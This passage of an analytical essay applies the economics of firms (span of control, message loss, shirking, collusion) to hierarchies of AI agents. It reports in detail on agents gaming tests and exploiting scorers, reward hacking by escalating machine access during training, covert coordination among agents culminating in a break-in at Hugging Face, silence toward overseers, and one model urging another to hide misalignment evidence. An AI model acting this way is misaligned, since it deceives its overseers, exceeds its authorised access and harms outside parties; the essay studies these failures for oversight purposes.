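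OpenAI's researchers already supervise more agents than the worked example allows. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day, up from half a day. If each agent produced two outputs an hour and each output took six minutes to review, a researcher would need nine hours a day to check them all. OpenAI's agents may well produce fewer, larger outputs, but each would then take longer to read.

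No one has yet established how many agents a person can supervise well. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) ask how many agents one expert could watch before getting too tired or making too many mistakes, but they leave the question open. They expect the answer to depend on the goal, the field, and how much an organisation values reliability over cost. They also distinguish the number of agents an AI orchestrator can direct from the number people can oversee. Copying AI managers could increase the number of agents directed without giving any person more time to read.

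They argue for closer oversight where mistakes are serious or irreversible and looser oversight of routine work. In the review formula, q then varies with the stakes. Suppose five of the 100 outputs that 50 agents produce each hour would be impossible to undo, such as a payment or a deleted database. A supervisor with time for ten reviews could check all five before they took effect, and about one in nineteen of the rest.

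## Do orders and reports survive being passed between AI agents?

A supervisor with more agents than she can check could have other agents direct them. Her orders would then reach the agents at the bottom second-hand, and their reports would reach her the same way.

Williamson's evidence that such retelling lowers fidelity came from Frederic Bartlett, a British psychologist who published experiments on serial reproduction in 1920 and 1932. Each person in a chain retold a passage, knowing only the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites. In another series, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognisable cat. The participants often believed that they had passed on everything important, so they had no reason to report a problem.

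Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn divide each retelling into four steps: one person formulates and transmits a message, and another receives and remembers it. Computers transmit text almost perfectly, and an agent can reread an order for as long as the text stays in its context. But the sender still has to formulate the message, and the receiver still has to interpret it.

Reports also lose information because a superior cannot read all of them. Suppose that each joiner in the furniture firm writes a page a day and each foreman condenses five pages into one. The owner then reads five pages in place of 25. If she adds a layer, she reads five in place of 125. Condensing is part of a foreman's job, so even if her foremen are honest, the owner learns only what they thought worth keeping. The economist Kenneth Boulding warned in 1966 that the heads of large, authoritarian organisations may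 end up "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

### Copying, rewording and dividing an order

How much of an order is lost at a hand-off depends on how the agent passes it on. If ordinary software attaches a copy of the owner's file to the next agent's instructions, every character arrives, even after a thousand hand-offs. A language model that retypes the file generates it piece by piece and can make mistakes.

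An agent that rewords an order can lose part of it. "Oak dining chair, seat 45 cm high" may become "wooden dining chair of normal height", and an agent that sees only the new wording cannot know that the original specified oak and a 45 cm seat.

Dividing an order into subtasks can go wrong even when every word is accurate. Suppose an order for forty chairs becomes one order for legs and another for seats. The owner never mentioned drilling holes, so somebody has to decide which order includes it. If neither does, both agents can do exactly what they were asked and the chairs still won't fit together.

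AI agents can pass on a message without loss only by copying it. Human firms can also send everyone the same memo, but they still lose control. People skim memos, and a general memo doesn't tell each worker what to do on a given day. An AI agent can take in the whole memo every time it starts a task, but it still needs instructions for its own part of the work.

### How small losses add up

If each hand-off loses a fraction ε of the intention that reaches it, the fidelity α is 1 − ε, and the total loss after k hand-offs is

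loss = 1 − (1 − ε)^k

If each hand-off loses 3% (ε = 0.03), 14.1% is lost after five hand-offs and 26.3% after ten. A six-layer hierarchy involves ten hand-offs when an order passes down through all the layers and the report on it passes back up. Keeping the loss after ten hand-offs below 10% would require limiting the loss at each one to about 1%.

Software can reduce this loss by attaching the owner's exact words to the instructions at every layer. An agent at the bottom can then compare its instructions with the original and catch a bad paraphrase made near the top, so wording errors no longer compound.

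Suppose that each link in a chain of command loses 2% of an order by rewording it and 1% by dividing the work poorly. Over ten links, the total loss is about 26%. If the original order is attached, the loss from rewording counts only once, at the last link, but the loss from division still compounds. The total falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99^10, or 11.4%, and most of it comes from division. Attaching the original doesn't reduce that part because the owner never said how to divide the work, such as who should drill the holes.

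Having the owner's original words doesn't prevent misinterpretation either. If she writes "normal height" and an agent takes this to mean the height of a bar stool, it may well make the same mistake each time it reads them.

Attaching everything also gives agents information they don't need. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can give each subordinate exactly the information its role requires. The test covered 33 commercial models and 110 scenarios, each with two to six roles and seven to thirteen pieces of information to distribute. On average the models passed 17.2% of the time, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 62.0%.

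An attempt failed the test if any role's instructions had even one missing or superfluous piece, and the average attempt had about two superfluous ones. The results show that models are poor at deciding what a subordinate needs to know, but not how much work would have gone wrong, because Sun and colleagues checked the instructions without running the subordinates. A designer who attaches the full order to every role's instructions avoids omissions but makes the contexts longer and more cluttered.

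### Telephone games with language models

Researchers have repeated Bartlett's experiment with language models in place of people. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, in which 20 texts were passed through chains of 50 steps. At each step a model had to rephrase the text, continue it or write a new one inspired by it. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, long and hard to read the texts became, but not whether the facts stayed correct.

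Texts that started out different often drifted towards similar values, which Perez and colleagues call attractors. Looser instructions strengthened the pull towards them. Drift in a consistent direction is worse for a hierarchy than random error, which may partly cancel out. If models tend to make a report slightly more cheerful each time they pass it on, the version that reaches the top of a tall hierarchy will be much too cheerful.

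In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how factual accuracy changed as small open models translated English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. A larger model judged how many of the claims in each version the original supported. One news item originally reported that a lorry driver had been fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After 100 rounds through Thai, it had become a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock, followed by an explosion.

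Chains through French, German or Dutch lost far less information than chains through Thai. The hardest test sent each text through four languages per round, with two models taking turns at random. By the tenth round, the original supported only 5.4% of the claims in the translated text. Ten rounds contain fifty translations, so an average loss of about 6% per translation is enough to produce this result.

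The compounding formula soon stopped holding. At a constant 94%, almost nothing would have survived 100 rounds, but the score only fell from 5.4% to 4%. A separate test with French varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, probably because the text had reached a wording that the model translated into French and back unchanged. In such a chain, ε falls to almost zero after the first few hand-offs, so extra layers do little further damage.

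The sizes of the losses are weak evidence about current agents, because companies don't pass on orders by translating them into Thai and back, and the models tested had only seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. The effect of instructions is more likely to carry over. Mohamed and colleagues found that more of the facts survived when the prompt forbade the model to add, omit or change anything than when it only asked for a translation.

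*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), which examines whether groups of language models can stand in for human societies in research, provides further evidence that instructions matter. It repeats a telephone game by Liu and colleagues, in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the message drifted from the original significantly faster. The instruction is a flaw in research on human behaviour, because it hides how the models behave without it, but developers who build hierarchies of agents can easily raise α by putting the same sentence in every agent's prompt.

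The experiment also included agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. They did not differ significantly from agents given no instruction about accuracy (p = 0.079), but the two groups may still have differed. The reported coefficient for this comparison was four times as large as the one for removing the accuracy instruction, though much less precise.

### Orders that change on the way down

Telephone games test only rewording, but *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple form of delegation. An orchestrator received a short list of independent questions, such as when each of five titles was released, but could not search the web. It sent each question to an executor, another copy of the same model that could search. The executor saw only the orchestrator's instruction, and the orchestrator saw only the executor's final answer. For comparison, a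 single agent did all the searching itself.

Across four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, single agents and orchestrators that had to delegate each answered 77% of questions correctly when the facts were old enough to be in the training data. For more recent facts, single agents got 75% right, orchestrators that had to delegate got 66%, and orchestrators that could choose whether to delegate got 64%. Results varied widely between models. The smallest did better with compulsory delegation in six of eight comparisons, while GPT-5 fell from 89% to 35% on recent economic growth figures.

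Part of the loss came from details that orchestrators added to the questions. The list included *The Night We Met*, a novel published in 2026, after GPT-5's training data ended. GPT-5 asked its executor for the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name. The executor answered 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the original question. When GPT-5 delegated questions about new books and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time. Single agents also guessed wrong, but they had both the search results and their own assumptions in view.

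Attaching the original request might not have helped here. The request listed titles without identifying them as books, and the orchestrator guessed "song" even though it had the whole list. An executor built on the same model could easily have made the same guess.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) uses the logs of 1,012 multi-agent runs, in which other researchers had labelled the failures, to estimate how often such misdirection happens. It estimates that about one brief in sixteen (ε ≈ 0.061) leads to work that misses what the sender asked for. At that rate, the compounding formula gives a loss of 27% after five briefs and 47% after ten.

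He also checked whether the formula fits. If briefs go wrong independently, runs with more hand-offs should fail more often. They did overall, but when each system was examined separately, only one showed the pattern clearly. The estimate of ε is probably too high, because runs that are going wrong tend to loop and log more hand-offs. The calculation of lost work also counts a misdirected agent's output as worthless, though some of it would usually be useful. The preprint has a single author, who worked with an AI research assistant, and the logs come from benchmark tests rather than from companies.

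### Reports that leave things out

The executors in *Lost in Delegation* also left important things out of their answers, such as the fact that a website had refused access. The orchestrator then sent another request that ran into the same obstacle. On items where a site refused access, single agents answered about 73% correctly, against 54% for orchestrators that had to delegate.

Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix this by telling executors to report pages they could not open. With compulsory delegation, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it reached as a single agent. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b got worse, falling from 73% to 64%. Orchestrators also sometimes repeated a question even after receiving a correct answer, which they did for 8.8% of correct answers about recent facts.

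The original order is short, so software can attach it on the way down for many agents to read. Executors could also attach everything they had read and done to their reports, but thousands of these reports would reach one reader. In the seven-layer furniture firm, the owner would receive full reports from 15,625 joiners. AI managers can read faster than people, but their work gets worse as their contexts fill up, and having to read everything removes much of the reason for delegating.

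So somebody has to select, and each layer of selection drops something. He models this with a power law. If an agent has b items in front of it, the chance that any one of them makes it into the agent's output is C × b^(−δ), where C is the chance for an item on its own and δ measures how quickly crowding reduces it. If N findings pass through k levels of agents, each of which summarises the same number of items, the number that reach the top is

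C^k × N^(1−δ)

The number of levels, k, affects the result only through C^k. Adding levels makes batches smaller, which reduces crowding at each level, but crowding then occurs at more levels, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each extra level therefore multiplies the result by C. From logs of AI research agents, He estimates δ at 0.34 and C at 0.57. With these values, one agent that reads 100 findings would carry about 12 forward. If ten agents each summarised ten findings for an eleventh, about 7 would get through.

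These figures probably exaggerate the loss. He measured C by taking searches that returned a single result and counting how often the agent referred to that result in its next step. The agent ignored the result 43% of the time, and was presumably often right to, because many results are irrelevant. He acknowledges that useless items count as lost. He also measured one agent's use of a search tool, rather than its use of a summary written by another agent.

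An accurate report can also lose information because of its form. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents that have to find out whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which of two equally likely types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If each reports the probability of a match, both report 50%, whichever types were ordered and delivered. These reports are accurate, but even together they don't show whether the types match. If the agents report the connector types instead, the answer is obvious.

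Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, used product specifications to test whether agents can send conclusions in place of evidence. Three models each got 44 of 60 cases right when agents sent probabilities, and all 60 when agents sent the specifications. In a different task, three agents each had a separate noisy sensor reading of the same machine, and their probabilities were enough to recover the exact answer. Conclusions substitute well for evidence when the pieces of evidence are independent signs of the same thing, but poorly when the answer depends on how the pieces fit together, as with chair legs and their holes.

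A superior who can't read all the evidence can ask for the part she needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries and a second agent, the receiver, needed a single entry, but messages could total only 64 tokens, or a few dozen words. When the table holder sent what it could without knowing which entry the receiver needed, the receiver answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the receiver asked first, it got all 100 right. A compact code that fit the whole table into one message worked just as well. The smallest model failed to send its question in 32 of 50 cases and gained nothing from the chance to ask.

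Agents could therefore keep their full records and send up short reports, and the superior could ask for details as needed. This works as long as she knows what to ask. In simulations by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, the boss eventually did not know what to ask.

### Could copies share their internal states?

Language may be an unnecessary bottleneck between copies of the same model. At each step a model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, and then picks a single token (a word or part of one), which discards most of the information in the activations. People have to use language because their brains differ, but copies of a model have identical weights. On this argument, one copy could send its activations directly to another, and the two would never misunderstand each other.

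A model keeps a record of everything in its context, called the key-value cache, which it uses at each step. A copy of the model that receives the sender's complete cache will give the same spread of answers to the next question as the sender would. But a copy that receives the complete text can compute the same cache itself, so sending the cache saves time but adds no meaning, unless the sender has also done some of its thinking in numbers that it never turned into words.

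Experiments with this kind of communication have had encouraging but limited results. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023), Pham and colleagues had models debate by sending weighted averages of the numbers that represent words. This improved accuracy on reasoning tests by 0.5% to 5% compared with debates in text. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou and colleagues had agents built on the same model pass on their caches, and reported accuracy gains of up to 14.6% and at least 70% less generated text. Both experiments used small groups of agents on questions with known answers, so they don't show that misunderstandings disappear or that an order would survive many layers.

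*Lost in Delegation* gives reasons to doubt the stronger claim. Its orchestrators and executors were already copies of the same model, and a main cause of their errors was that the orchestrator had misunderstood the question. If GPT-5 had sent its internal state instead of a sentence, the executor would have received an even more accurate copy of its mistaken belief that *The Night We Met* was a song.

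An agent can also receive information and fail to use it. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, the final reader received a complete table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When allowed more reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly. The table was passed as text, but a model could also overlook information passed in a cache.

A manager with ten subordinates can read their text reports one after another, but it cannot simply join their cached internal states, because the numbers stored for each token depend on all the tokens before it. Caches also take up far more space than text. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, each token takes up about 330 kilobytes in the cache, compared with roughly four bytes as text.

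The people who oversee the agents would lose the most. Anyone who reads GPT-5's instruction to its executor can spot the mistaken word "song" in seconds. In a cache, the same mistake would be spread over millions of numbers that nobody can read. A company could require agents to attach a written summary to every transfer, but that summary would be another rewording, and nobody could check it directly against the numbers.

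## Do AI subordinates have interests of their own?

GPT-5 made an honest mistake when it sent its executor to look for a song instead of a novel. Human subordinates may also change orders because they would rather do something else, and the second premise of the classical models is that many do. A joiner, for example, may prefer resting to planing oak, or building a cabinet to building a fortieth identical chair.

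In economists' models, a subordinate has interests of his own if his behaviour consistently serves an end that differs from the owner's. An AI agent can meet that definition whether or not it experiences anything.

### Why joiners slack, and what it costs to stop them

Work is tiring, so a worker would rather put in less effort. The owner can't see all of his effort, so a worker who slacks often keeps his pay. To discourage slacking, she has to make the job worth more to him than his next best one and dismiss anyone she catches slacking. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz gave this argument its standard form in 1984.

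A simplified version that covers a single day shows how it works. A joiner earns a wage w, and a day of honest effort costs him e. If he slacks, his foreman catches him with probability q, and he then has to fall back on other work worth u. Honest work leaves him with w − e, and slacking leaves him with (1 − q)w + qu on average. He works honestly if

q(w − u) ≥ e, or equivalently w ≥ u + e/q

If effort costs a worker £20, other work is worth £100 to him and the foreman catches one slacker in four, the wage has to be at least £180. An owner who could see effort directly would need to pay only £120, so hidden effort costs her £60.

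The more joiners a foreman supervises, the higher the wage needed to keep them honest. If he can watch only one of his s joiners at a time, q is 1/s and the lowest wage that keeps them honest is u + es. This is £180 with four joiners per foreman and £300 with ten.

Slacking is also a problem when the owner can see output but not who produced it. If two joiners split the value of each chair equally, and an extra hour of care costs one of them £10 and adds £15 to the chair, he would receive only £7.50 of that, so he doesn't bother. Holmstrom and Tirole show that no way of dividing the proceeds solves this, because each joiner would have to receive the full value of whatever he adds, and their shares can't add up to more than the whole.

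The monitor in Alchian and Demsetz's theory has a reason to watch the workers, because he keeps whatever is left after paying them. But Holmstrom and Tirole point out that monitors in real firms rarely keep the profit. A foreman on a salary can slack too, so somebody has to watch him.

### What remains when effort costs nothing

If an agent doesn't dislike work, e is zero. The condition for honest work becomes w ≥ u however small q is, so a wider span of control no longer raises the wage needed for honest work. A joiner like this would also have no reason to withhold an extra hour of work on a shared chair, and nobody would have to check that the foremen were doing their jobs.

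Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that most people dislike work, but developers can "ostensibly" design an agent's reward function so that it does not shirk, which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary. If so, firms of agents would not face one of the main obstacles to unlimited growth in human firms.

The word "ostensibly" is needed because a developer could accidentally train something like laziness into an agent. Computing time costs money, so a developer might penalise long answers, and the agent might learn to skip checks that nobody scores. The agent would then tend to avoid effort, as classical models assume subordinates do, though the developer would have created that tendency and could remove it.

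The employer's means of influence weaken along with the problem. An agent may gain something by departing from its orders even if effort costs it nothing. Call this gain b and put it in place of e in the condition for honest work:

q(w − u) ≥ b

An agent has no wage to lose and no other job to go to, so w and u are both zero. The left side is then zero even if the supervisor catches every departure, and the agent stays honest only if it gains nothing by departing. The owner has to use training to make that gain, b, zero, or deny the agent the access it would need to depart.

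She does have powers that no employer has over a joiner. She can retrain the agent, restore an earlier version, or shut down every copy at once. These powers can stop bad behaviour from recurring, but the prospect of shutdown deters only an agent that treats it as a loss. Such an agent would also have a reason to conceal its faults.

Unlike a wage, the numerical reward that developers use in training is not something the agent collects and spends. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the agent's attempts and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. When training ends, the scoring stops and the agent keeps only the tendencies that the scores produced.

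### Gaps in the objective

Those tendencies can differ from what the owner wants even if the agent is neither lazy nor greedy. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield made this argument in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), where they compare a reward function to a contract because both leave things out.

Holmstrom and Tirole illustrate the problem with a buyer and a seller who agree today to exchange a good tomorrow. An invention may make the design obsolete overnight, but they can't write it into the contract because they don't know what it will be. In the theory of Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, whoever owns the assets in question then has the right to decide what happens.

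Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, where a vase stands in the way. A human mover would walk around the vase even though his contract doesn't cover it, because law and custom supply the missing term. The robot's reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot takes the quickest route and knocks it over.

The owner of an AI agent has the legal right to decide what happens in such a gap, but she is usually absent when it appears, so the agent decides according to the inclinations its training gave it. An agent built on a language model would probably walk around the vase, because it knows most of the customs that fill gaps in human contracts. The important question is whether it acts on that knowledge when the reward favors doing something else.

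Hadfield and Koh raise the same difficulty in the chapter where they predict an end to shirking. They call the reward an unavoidably incomplete contract and conclude of AI systems that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

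The two claims are compatible, but the second limits the first. If an agent never shirks, the owner can stop monitoring how hard it works, but she still has to check what it is working toward. Diligence may even make a wrong objective more harmful, because the agent would keep pursuing it after a human joiner who was gluing chairs badly had gone home for the day.

A developer can also reward the wrong behaviour without noticing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, gives examples from the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time, but its tools could not set the time. It took full control of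 its machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

Rewards like these make the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems increased over one of the training runs that produced the main model in the break-in. It says it had fixed the great majority of the cheats it noticed, but very large training runs include some tasks that can't be solved as intended, and an agent gains from looking for another way to complete them.

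### Cheating on tests

The June test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this matters to an employer. METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to uncover the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

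| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the suite can measure. METR also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

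The gap between the top and bottom rows is still useful to anyone who employs agents. If a supervisor checks only whether the tests pass, an agent appears able to handle tasks more than twenty times as long as when she also checks how it passed them. In the shirking model, slacking reduces a worker's output, so a supervisor who sees too few chairs knows that something is wrong, whereas an agent that games the tests increases the output she can see.

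METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because if detection works this well, it would probably have caught subtler misconduct too. METR adds that a future model with a cleaner record might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Wrong goal or no steady goal?

Not every departure from an order shows that an agent has an interest of its own. If the owner asks for seats 45 cm high and an agent makes all of them 50 cm high, it is consistently aiming at the wrong height. An agent that makes half of them 40 cm high and half 50 cm high has the same average squared error (25 cm²), but it isn't aiming at any particular wrong height.

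Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to separate misdirected from erratic behaviour. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how far individual results scatter around that average. Their measure of incoherence, variance divided by total error, is 0 for the agent that always makes 50 cm seats and 1 for the agent that alternates.

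The researchers usually ran each model at least 30 times on the same question. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety, and the models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although it was about as accurate.

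Larger models in the Qwen3 family were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of capable AI to look often like industrial accidents and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Scattered errors would be fairly good news for a hierarchy, because the owner can average them out or ask for another attempt. But the method measures results, and an agent with a consistent goal can produce scattered results. An agent determined to pass a test may try a different trick on each run, and some tricks will work better than others. The programming measure counts the tests that a model's code passes, so it would record no errors for an agent that passed every test by cheating. Hägele and colleagues say that their findings make research on wrongly specified goals and on cheating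 for reward relatively more important.

Direct evidence of wrong goals was thin until recently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rates the evidence for strategic deception and for cheating on rewards as "weakly plausible", a judgement about the quality of the studies, not a probability. Models deceived in several experiments, but often in artificial situations, and the studies don't establish whether the models were pursuing a goal or repeating a pattern that the prompt suggested. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use.

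### When the foreman sides with the joiner

A supervisor can also have interests of his own, and they may coincide with those of the people he watches. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses this by adding a supervisor to the usual pair of owner and worker and letting the supervisor and the worker make a secret deal.

In the furniture firm, for example, a batch of chairs takes a joiner £60 worth of effort if the timber is good and £100 worth if it is full of knots. He knows which kind of timber he has, but the owner sees only the finished chairs. She therefore has to pay £100 to be sure of getting them, which leaves him £40 ahead when the timber is good.

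The owner hires a foreman, who sometimes finds proof that the timber is good. He can hide the proof but not forge it. If he shows it to her, she pays £60 and saves £40. The joiner would therefore pay the foreman up to £40 to keep quiet, so the owner has to offer a £40 reward for proof to outbid him, which uses up the whole saving.

Deals between supervisor and worker are seldom so easy. If the joiner can offer only favours, and each favour is worth half as much to the foreman as it costs the joiner, a reward of £20 is enough. The owner may also recover part of the reward by lowering the foreman's basic pay, but a foreman who dislikes risk will want compensation for the uncertainty. A secret deal also depends on trust, because no court will enforce it.

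Most of these obstacles disappear when copies of one model oversee each other, but the remedy disappears too, because the owner can't offer the supervising copy £40. The subordinate copy has no money to offer either, but if training has left both copies with a tendency to put a passing score above honest work, the supervisor may let cheating through without being offered anything.

The same reasoning also works in the owner's favour. If training has made the model report faults honestly, every copy in the hierarchy should tend to do so, and none would be open to bribery. Using copies therefore makes it likely that the supervisor and the subordinate will share any fault, but it doesn't make collusion inevitable. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol mentions incidents at OpenAI in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, but does not describe how the other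 instance responded.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case followed within weeks. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a system they all used to install software. About 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

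METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what the agents did. Three investigators, one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

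The trouble started with tasks that had no solution. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its models rarely gave up, and that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to use the board.

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. They did not simply submit these answers, because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the answers would have earned full marks. The agents spent days trying to get round a scorer that did not exist, and their search for information about it led to the break-in.

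The agents also set up something like a hierarchy. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents developed signals for claiming a task, pausing and vetoing, although they still duplicated work and quarrelled. Orders passed fairly well from agent to agent, but they did not come from OpenAI. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

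### Why did so many agents join?

METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 participants gave in their written reasoning during the hour when most joined. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
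| Exploration without a definite purpose | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and what an agent writes may not reflect what caused its behaviour. Even so, the figures fit some explanations better than others.

One explanation is that the agents had read the same paper and drawn the same wrong conclusion about the scorer. This shared mistake explains why nearly all of them wanted the same information and why the cheating took the form it did, but it doesn't explain why they cheated at all. Without it, they would probably have submitted their false answers on the first evening, and OpenAI would have had many perfect scores instead of a break-in.

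Another explanation is imitation. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task but added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Yet a similar jump would occur if hundreds of near-identical agents each judged for itself that the new opening was worth trying. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving isolated agents the same opening without telling them that others were using it. METR could not run that test on the main model because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

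The agents may also have shared goals that their training gave them. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had trained the main model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". Agents shared useful discoveries, and METR noticed none of the attempts to live off others' work that the theory of joint production predicts for people. Some agents risked or ended their own attempts so that the rest could learn about the scorer.

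These sacrifices were smaller than they seem, because many of the agents thought they had already disqualified themselves. One of them, which still had a very large budget, wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero" before it agreed. Others held back, including the agent that had first proposed one type of risky experiment. It called off its own version minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its result too great. The agents behaved as though they valued a passing score, although the score would have gained them nothing.

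Training for persistence, teamwork and high scores probably explains most of what happened, including the cheating and the mutual help. The mistaken belief gave some agents a target, and the others joined in through the message board. This is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, because instructions to collaborate and keep trying don't specify with whom, for what purpose, or when to stop. The agents knew the missing terms, since many wrote that the attack was out of scope or asked whether it was ethical, but they usually carried on.

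There is less evidence that the agents had a lasting hostility to their owner. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer and other automated checks. Circumstances also mattered a great deal. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI later found that models in a similar test were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when given the software and standing instructions of ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI was testing its own product, but if the result is right, a fuller contract makes such break-ins less likely.

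### Who told the owner?

None of the agents in METR's records tried to alert a person. A search of the whole set found only between three and six agents that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their job, and others that they saw no way to do it. In Tirole's model the joiner has to bribe the foreman to stay silent, but these agents stayed silent without a bribe. But nobody had appointed them as supervisors, so an explicit duty to report and an easy way to do it might have changed the outcome.

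The agents occasionally restrained themselves or each other. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, and the agent that had asked for permission obeyed. But they took such questions to the message board, which they treated as a legitimate authority, and the agents posting there were busy with the break-in.

METR's own inquiry came closer to a test of copies overseeing copies, because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the records, which were very long. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to a program under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer, also Sol, suggested that the first might have been too harsh,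 since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

METR did not catch Sol lying, but it could not rule out that Sol had lied. The leniency may also have been unrelated to kinship, since most of the agents under review ran on a different model, and a careless reviewer built on any model might accept an agent's own account of events. Giving the same records to a reviewer from another developer would help show whether kinship was the cause.

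## Can inspection replace supervision?

METR's investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in because the agents had left tens of thousands of messages and a written record of much of their reasoning. A furniture maker who wants to know how her joiners spent last Tuesday has no such record, so she pays foremen to watch them. If she could read a record of everything the joiners did, she might need far fewer foremen.

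Inspection could take over only one of the three jobs that Mookherjee's *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009) lists for managers, which is supervising people. The other two are processing information and making decisions on the owner's behalf. In Calvo and Wellisz's 1978 model, managers only supervise. They found that the limit on a firm's size depends on whether employees can tell when somebody is watching them.

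### A firm where everyone watches someone

In the model, everybody has the same tastes and chooses what fraction a of the week to work, from 0 to 1. A foreman divides his time equally among his joiners. With probability q he finds out how much a given joiner worked, and the owner then pays the joiner only for that time, which comes to wa if a full week's wage is w. Otherwise the joiner gets the whole w. He chooses a to maximise

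q·u(wa) + (1 − q)·u(w) − v(a)

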